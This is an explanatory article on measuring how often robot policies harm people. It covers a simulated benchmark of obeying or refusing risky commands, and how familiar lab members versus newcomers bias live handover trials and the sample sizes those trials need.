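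Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four policies, whose unsafe rates ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent in the standard test. They then ran stress tests with three new personas, less reliable risk estimates and other changes, including harm probabilities as low as 0.10 and as high as 0.95. The unsafe rates rose about sixfold, to between 8.3 and 11.4 per cent. The four policies stayed in the same order, so the benchmark may be more useful for ranking policies than for predicting their unsafe rates. But both rankings come from the same simulator, and there is no ranking from live trials to compare them with.

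The benchmark uses ratings from 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, who read ten short descriptions of risky requests and rated a robot's response. On a seven-point scale, their trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed and more than 6 when it refused with concern or offered a safer alternative. These ratings helped set how trust and blame change in the simulator, but they don't measure how often obeying a bad command injures someone. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe the benchmark as simulation-only and plan to follow it with videos, trials in which a hidden operator controls the robot, and small tests on real robots.

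A live check would have to measure both parts of the formula. Independent judges would first label each command as safe or risky, without knowing how the robot responded. The experimenters would then count how often the robot obeyed the risky commands and how often obeying broke a stated safety rule. They could use harmless substitutes, such as cold water for boiling oil, and count a spill within a set distance of a person as a violation. They would also need to record refusals of safe commands, since a robot that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

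Measuring obedience and harm in the same trials would be slow. If the robot obeys 4 per cent of risky commands, people would have to give about 1,475 commands for it to obey 59, the number needed to put the probability of harm below 5 per cent if no harm occurs. It would be quicker to measure obedience with real people and to measure harm separately, by ordering the robot to carry out the risky tasks with nobody nearby.

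Multiplying the two results would give the live rate only if people did not affect what happens after the robot obeys, but they might step back from an overloaded crate or try to catch it. If the robot refuses, they may also repeat the command, reword it or lift the crate themselves, so a live study would have to keep observing them after the refusal.

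## What participants who know the robot can and cannot show

People who already work in the laboratory are the easiest to recruit for a live trial. They are nearby, know where the emergency stop is, and need little instruction. But they also know how the robot moves, which can change the violation rate the trial is meant to measure.

### How familiarity can move a violation rate

Suppose that under a handover policy, the gripper tends to drift left just before it stops. A colleague who has watched it for weeks holds out a hand slightly to the right, perhaps without noticing, and the gripper misses their fingers. A newcomer doesn't make this adjustment, so the gripper touches their fingers.

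Participants who know the robot may also wait until the arm has stopped before they reach, or catch a screwdriver that the robot is about to drop. They may press the emergency stop early. If the experimenters discard the stopped trial, they leave a likely violation out of the record, so they should count stopped trials separately.

The same knowledge can raise the rate. The engineer who trained the policy may put a hand where the gripper is going to see what the drift does. Someone who has worked beside the arm for months without injury may stand closer to it than a stranger would.

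The violation rate with newcomers could therefore be higher or lower than the rate with familiar participants. Familiarity can also distort comparisons between policies, because participants usually know an older policy better than a new one.

Familiarity can also produce a false match with the simulator. A participant who knows that the simulated hand stays still may well hold still. The live rate then matches the simulated one partly because the participant imitated the simulation.

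Newcomers also change through the novelty effect, a change in behaviour or opinion that occurs because something is new and fades with repetition. A person may freeze at the first handover, poke at the gripper out of curiosity at the second and pay it little attention by the tenth. Which encounters matter most depends on the robot's job. A robot that hands out parcels in a railway station mostly serves strangers, while one on an assembly line passes tools to the same trained workers thousands of times. For the assembly line, experienced participants are the right people to test if their experience resembles the workers', so an engineer who knows how the policy was trained is still a poor stand-in.

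### Twelve rounds beside a robot arm

In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) followed 40 students with no experience working with physical robots. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. The 12 rounds took about 20 minutes. The team used 452 usable videos to measure how long participants stood idle when they could have been working, and how long they moved at the same time as the arm.

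Participants paused more in the early rounds, mainly the second to the fifth, and later worked more while the arm was moving. This trend appears in the averages for each round but had no separate statistical test. Practice at screwing on nuts could also have shortened the pauses, whatever participants thought of the robot. Even so, newcomers' behaviour beside a robot seems to change within minutes.

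The study reports no count of contacts, so its results do not show whether this change makes contact more or less likely. Participants who pause less spend more time with their hands near a moving arm, but they may also have learned to predict where it will go. If the arm touches a person about once in every 100 seconds of shared movement, and practice raises shared movement from 5 to 10 seconds a round, the chance of a touch in each round roughly doubles, even though neither the person nor the robot has become clumsier.

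Participants' comfort ratings and behaviour depended on different factors. The team varied the arm's speed, how far its work area overlapped with the participant's, and whether its path made its target easy to guess. More overlap made participants less comfortable, while speed and path had no significant effect on comfort. Pausing depended on the combination of speed and path, an effect that a comfort questionnaire would not have shown. In the early rounds, when the path was meant to make the target easy to guess, participants paused considerably more if the arm was slow than if it was fast.

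The study found no effect of speed on comfort, but this is weak evidence that there is none. With 20 people at each speed, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

### Experience and mistakes

*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) compared people who had interacted with robots before with people who had not. Participants followed instructions on a two-armed robot's screen to build a toy racing car from parts the robot picked up for them. A hidden operator controlled the robot and, for some participants, made it miss a part, give wrong instructions or do both. The analysis covered 13 people who had interacted with robots before and five who had not.

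Nine of the 18 participants needed help from a member of the team. Prior experience had no significant effect on who needed help, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their results invalidate the hypothesis that experience affects performance. The sample was far too small to support that conclusion. Their published statistic implies that the nine were either three newcomers and six experienced participants, or two and seven. With nine people needing help, the exact test they used could have reached significance only if all five newcomers were among them, or none were. If four of the five newcomers and only five of the 13 experienced participants had needed help, the p-value would still have been 0.29, although the newcomers' rate would have been twice as high.

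After the task, newcomers gave the robot higher intelligence ratings than experienced participants did. This was the only significant result among 20 tests of the effect of prior experience. If experience made no difference, 20 tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce one false positive on average, so this result also needs confirmation.

People who know a robot may be better at correcting its mistakes. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained policies on corrections from people who watched the robot work and steered it when something went wrong. Policies improved less with corrections from 14 newcomers than with those from two members of the research team. In a task that involved scooping almonds into a bag, the newcomers' corrections reduced the rate of full success to zero for one of the two training methods.

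The groups differed in equipment as well as experience, since on the physical robot the team members used a virtual-reality controller and the newcomers used a different device. The participants were also steering the robot remotely instead of standing in its path. The comparison makes it plausible that an experienced receiver could rescue a bad handover, but it does not measure how often.

### Experience and opinions

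In *Social Impressions of the NAO Robot and its Impact on Physiology*, Mishra and Welch (2023) had 30 adults (mean age 21) ask a small humanoid robot prepared questions. The robot spoke in one of two voices and moved either smoothly or jerkily, which made four conditions. The participants' experience with robots ranged from none to having completed projects with them.

Experience had no significant effect on how safe the robot seemed in any of the four conditions. It did affect how much people liked the robot in three conditions, where the most experienced group liked it most, and how human the robot seemed in one. The result for safety is again inconclusive, because a study of thirty people divided among four levels of experience would detect even a conventionally large effect less than half the time.

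Even a larger study of safety ratings could not replace a count of contacts. The likeability result suggests a separate problem. If experienced people like robots more in general, a policy may get better ratings in the laboratory than it would from the public, even if the robot touches both groups equally often.

### The same 25 people, enough for one question only

Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, calculated how much their sample could show. In their second experiment, 25 people, 76 per cent of them familiar with robots, memorised a sequence of colours and rebuilt it with blocks. A small humanoid robot gave spoken instructions. In half of the conditions, it also looked towards the next correct group of blocks and changed its eye colour in response to each choice.

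With sequences of eight colours, participants made fewer errors when the robot gave these extra cues. Campos and Adorno then used their estimates to simulate 1,000 new studies of 25 people each. Only 41 per cent of these met their criterion for confirming the effect on errors, so 25 people were too few to test it reliably. That number was enough for the participants' ratings of how efficient the interaction was, for which 90 per cent of the simulated studies met the criterion.

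The 41 per cent chance of confirming the effect is based on the effect size in the original experiment, and it would be lower if the true effect were smaller. That experiment counted participants' own errors in a memory task, so the figure does not apply to robots that touch people. It does illustrate that a sample size suited to a questionnaire may not suit a count of events.

Some researchers deliberately choose experienced participants. Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 16 people, mostly with a background in computer science, because they expected them to have a more realistic view of what robots can do. The participants had to stop a ball-shaped robot from rolling off a table. None of eight ratings differed significantly between the robot's two ways of behaving. On the seven-point discomfort scale, however,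 the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.83 points in one direction to 0.08 in the other, so a difference of about 0.8 points remains possible.

These participants rated their experience of interacting with robots at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but their experience with this robot at 1.9. Someone who knows robots well can still be surprised by this one. Asking participants only whether they are "familiar with robots" doesn't distinguish familiarity with robots in general from familiarity with the robot being tested.

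### Who usually takes part

The samples in these studies have a lot in common.

| Study | People analysed | Who they were | Experience with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 18 | Mostly people in technical fields | 13 had interacted with one |
| Howell and colleagues | 40 | Students at one university, all with a technical background | None at university level |
| Mishra and Welch | 30 | Adults with a mean age of 21 | From none to completed projects |
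| Campos and Adorno, second experiment | 25 | People with at least some university education | 76% familiar with robots |
| Scheunemann and colleagues | 16 | Mostly university staff and students | 4.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Smith and colleagues | 14 | Adults with a mean age of 30 | 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5 |

The newcomers to robots in the study by Howell and colleagues were familiar with other technology. An older person with a stiff shoulder might hold out a hand quite differently, and a simulator adjusted to match students could mispredict that movement.

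Researchers in the field have worried about such samples for years. *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, by Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, classified more than 100 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, compared the field's practices with those of disciplines in which large projects had failed to reproduce many published results. They argue that studies of people with robots may have similar problems. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, which summarises this debate, describes small samples and low statistical power as widespread. It also explains that replications are rare because laboratories use many different robots, which are often expensive or proprietary.

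Violation rates are particularly hard for other laboratories to check, because each rate is specific to one policy on one machine. Another laboratory would need the same policy and nearly the same hardware, whereas a finding about trust might reappear with a different robot.

If a paper does not state whether its participants worked in the laboratory, readers cannot tell whether its violation rate comes from lab members or outsiders. In *A Review and Recommendations on Reporting Recruitment and Compensation Information*, Cordero, Groechel and Matarić examined papers from two conferences because researchers had complained that published studies often lack the information needed to repeat them. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* likewise describes the field as having fallen behind others in making its results reproducible.

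### Five laboratory members, ten trials each

Suppose five laboratory members each take ten objects from a robot, and the robot never touches anyone's hand. If the 50 trials were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 5.8 per cent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3 between trials by the same person, the effective sample size is only about 14, and the bound rises to about 20 per cent.

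The value of 0.3 is a guess, but counting people instead of trials makes it unnecessary. Call a person affected if at least one of their ten handovers would contain a violation. If none of five randomly chosen people is affected, the bound for a record without violations applies, with people in place of trials:

**upper bound on the share of people affected = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45 per cent**

Even if the five participants were a random sample of future users, the same trials could therefore produce a violation with up to 45 per cent of people. Giving each participant 100 handovers would provide stronger evidence about that person, but the bound would still be 45 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent would take 59 participants with no violations.

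The five are not a random sample, and no interval can correct for that. The violation rate among all users combines two groups:

**overall rate = share of familiar users × their rate + share of newcomers × their rate**

If nine users in ten are newcomers, the 50 trials concern only the first term, which covers a tenth of users. Even if the rate with familiar users were zero, the overall rate could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent, because the trials included no newcomers.

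A developer could use trials with laboratory members to estimate the violation rate with newcomers only by assuming how the two rates are related. If laboratory members avoided three out of four violations that would occur with newcomers, a 20 per cent rate with newcomers would become 5 per cent in the laboratory, and there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no violations in 50 independent trials there. But the figure of three out of four is invented, and finding the real one would require trials with newcomers.

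### Why developers should still run such trials

Trials with colleagues make sense as a first step because colleagues can recognise a fault, step back and stop the robot, and they understand the risk they are accepting. Researchers should find faults such as the arm swinging wide at start-up before members of the public take part.

These trials also reveal faults in the robot and in the procedure. Pilot sessions by Erickson and colleagues, for example, exposed a flaw in their simulated bodies. During their second experiment, Campos and Adorno found that participants sometimes obstructed the camera's view of a block they had just placed, and that the system sometimes counted one block twice. They had to watch the recordings afterwards to remove the resulting errors. A few sessions with colleagues might have exposed both problems in time to fix them.

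Colleagues are less likely to discover problems that come from not knowing the task. In the first experiment by Campos and Adorno, two participants apparently did not realise that the first colour on the screen already belonged to the sequence, and they kept pointing to the next one. One made 26 more errors in the first of two conditions than in the second, while the other made 11 more in the second than in the first. Someone who had helped design the task would be very unlikely to make this mistake.

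A few participants who know the robot can also reveal a large mismatch with the simulator. Suppose 2 per cent of simulated handovers have a violation. If the live rate were the same, at most 18 per cent of people would have at least one violation in ten handovers, and the chance that three or more of five people would have one is at most 4.6 per cent. This limit holds even if some people are much more prone to violations than others, because the violations would then be concentrated in fewer people.

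If three out of five colleagues were affected, the developers would have good reason to distrust the simulated rate before inviting anyone else. They should first check whether those three provoked the behavior. If the three reached into the gripper on purpose, the simulated rate might still be accurate for people who wait with an open hand, but the simulator would be missing something that real people can do.

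### A better small study

For 100 live trials, 20 newcomers doing five handovers each are a better choice than five colleagues doing 20 each. At an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the newcomers' trials give about as much information as 45 independent trials, compared with 15 for the colleagues' trials. Newcomers are also much more like the people who will use the robot.

Before the session, the experimenters should ask separately about experience with robots in general and with this robot. Smith and colleagues asked about both robotics and controlling a robot arm, and excluded one person who gave the highest rating for each. During the session, participants should receive only the instructions a real user would get. If the task itself needs practice, they can practise without the robot, so that they understand the task before they first encounter the robot. In their second experiment, Campos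 and Adorno included a practice round in which all instructions came from a screen and the robot took no part.

**First encounters.** The 20 first handovers are worth analysing separately. They come from 20 different people, so the simple formulas for independent trials apply. If 15 per cent of newcomers would have a violation at their first handover, there is a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one among the 20. As in the earlier examples with 20 trials, three violations would be enough to reject a simulated rate of 2 per cent, and zero violations would give an upper bound of 14 per cent on the true rate. The other 80 handovers show how the rate changes as people get used to the robot.

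Each newcomer has only one first encounter, so comparing two policies on first encounters requires a separate group for each. With 20 people per policy, the study would probably detect only a very large difference, such as one between rates of 10 and 50 per cent. A study of this size is better suited to comparing one policy's rate with its simulated rate.

Online video studies can sometimes help developers choose the number of participants for a live trial. In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people online videos of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. The robot waited, spoke, turned its head, or spoke and turned its head. The team calculated from the results that a live comparison of two of these behaviours would need 22 people. They ran it with 26, and it confirmed the online finding. This method works for opinions that differ strongly between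 conditions. It does not work for violations such as bumping into people, because the robot in a video cannot touch the viewer. For those, developers have to start from the simulated rate and the smallest difference that would matter to them.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise keeping the evaluator from knowing which policy is running, and that advice applies here too. Scorers should also not know whether a clip shows a first or a fifth handover, because their expectations can affect whether they count a brush against the sleeve as a touch. The robot's movements may still reveal the policy, so scorers also need a written definition of a touch.

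Two people should score some of the same clips. Simple agreement between them is misleading when violations are rare. If each scorer marked a random 5 per cent of clips as violations, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent of all clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa would be 0 for two scorers who labeled at random and 1 for perfect agreement. Howell and colleagues had two team members label the pauses in their videos and obtained a kappa of 0.86 on the tenth of the data that both scored.

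Asking participants about faults cannot replace scoring. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, five of the ten people who worked with a faultless robot reported at least one fault, and one person whose robot gave wrong instructions reported none.

A total count of violations may not show how many each person had or when they happened. The table shows two invented studies, each with 20 newcomers and five handovers per person.

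| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in all handovers | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Violations in first handovers | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Violations in later handovers | 0 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| People with at least one violation | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Both studies would report a violation rate of 6 per cent. In study 1, the robot touches almost a third of newcomers at the first handover and nobody afterwards, so a slower first approach or a short demonstration might solve the problem. In study 2, all the violations involve two people, who had three each. They may have become careless or may hold out their hands in a way that the policy cannot handle. The developers should watch the recordings of these two people before changing anything.

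Results from colleagues belong in a separate table, since adding their failure-free trials to either study would lower the measured failure rate without making the robot safer for newcomers. Journals and conferences often leave little room for such detail, so Bagchi et al. propose a standard appendix for omitted information in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*. A table with one row per participant would fit there.
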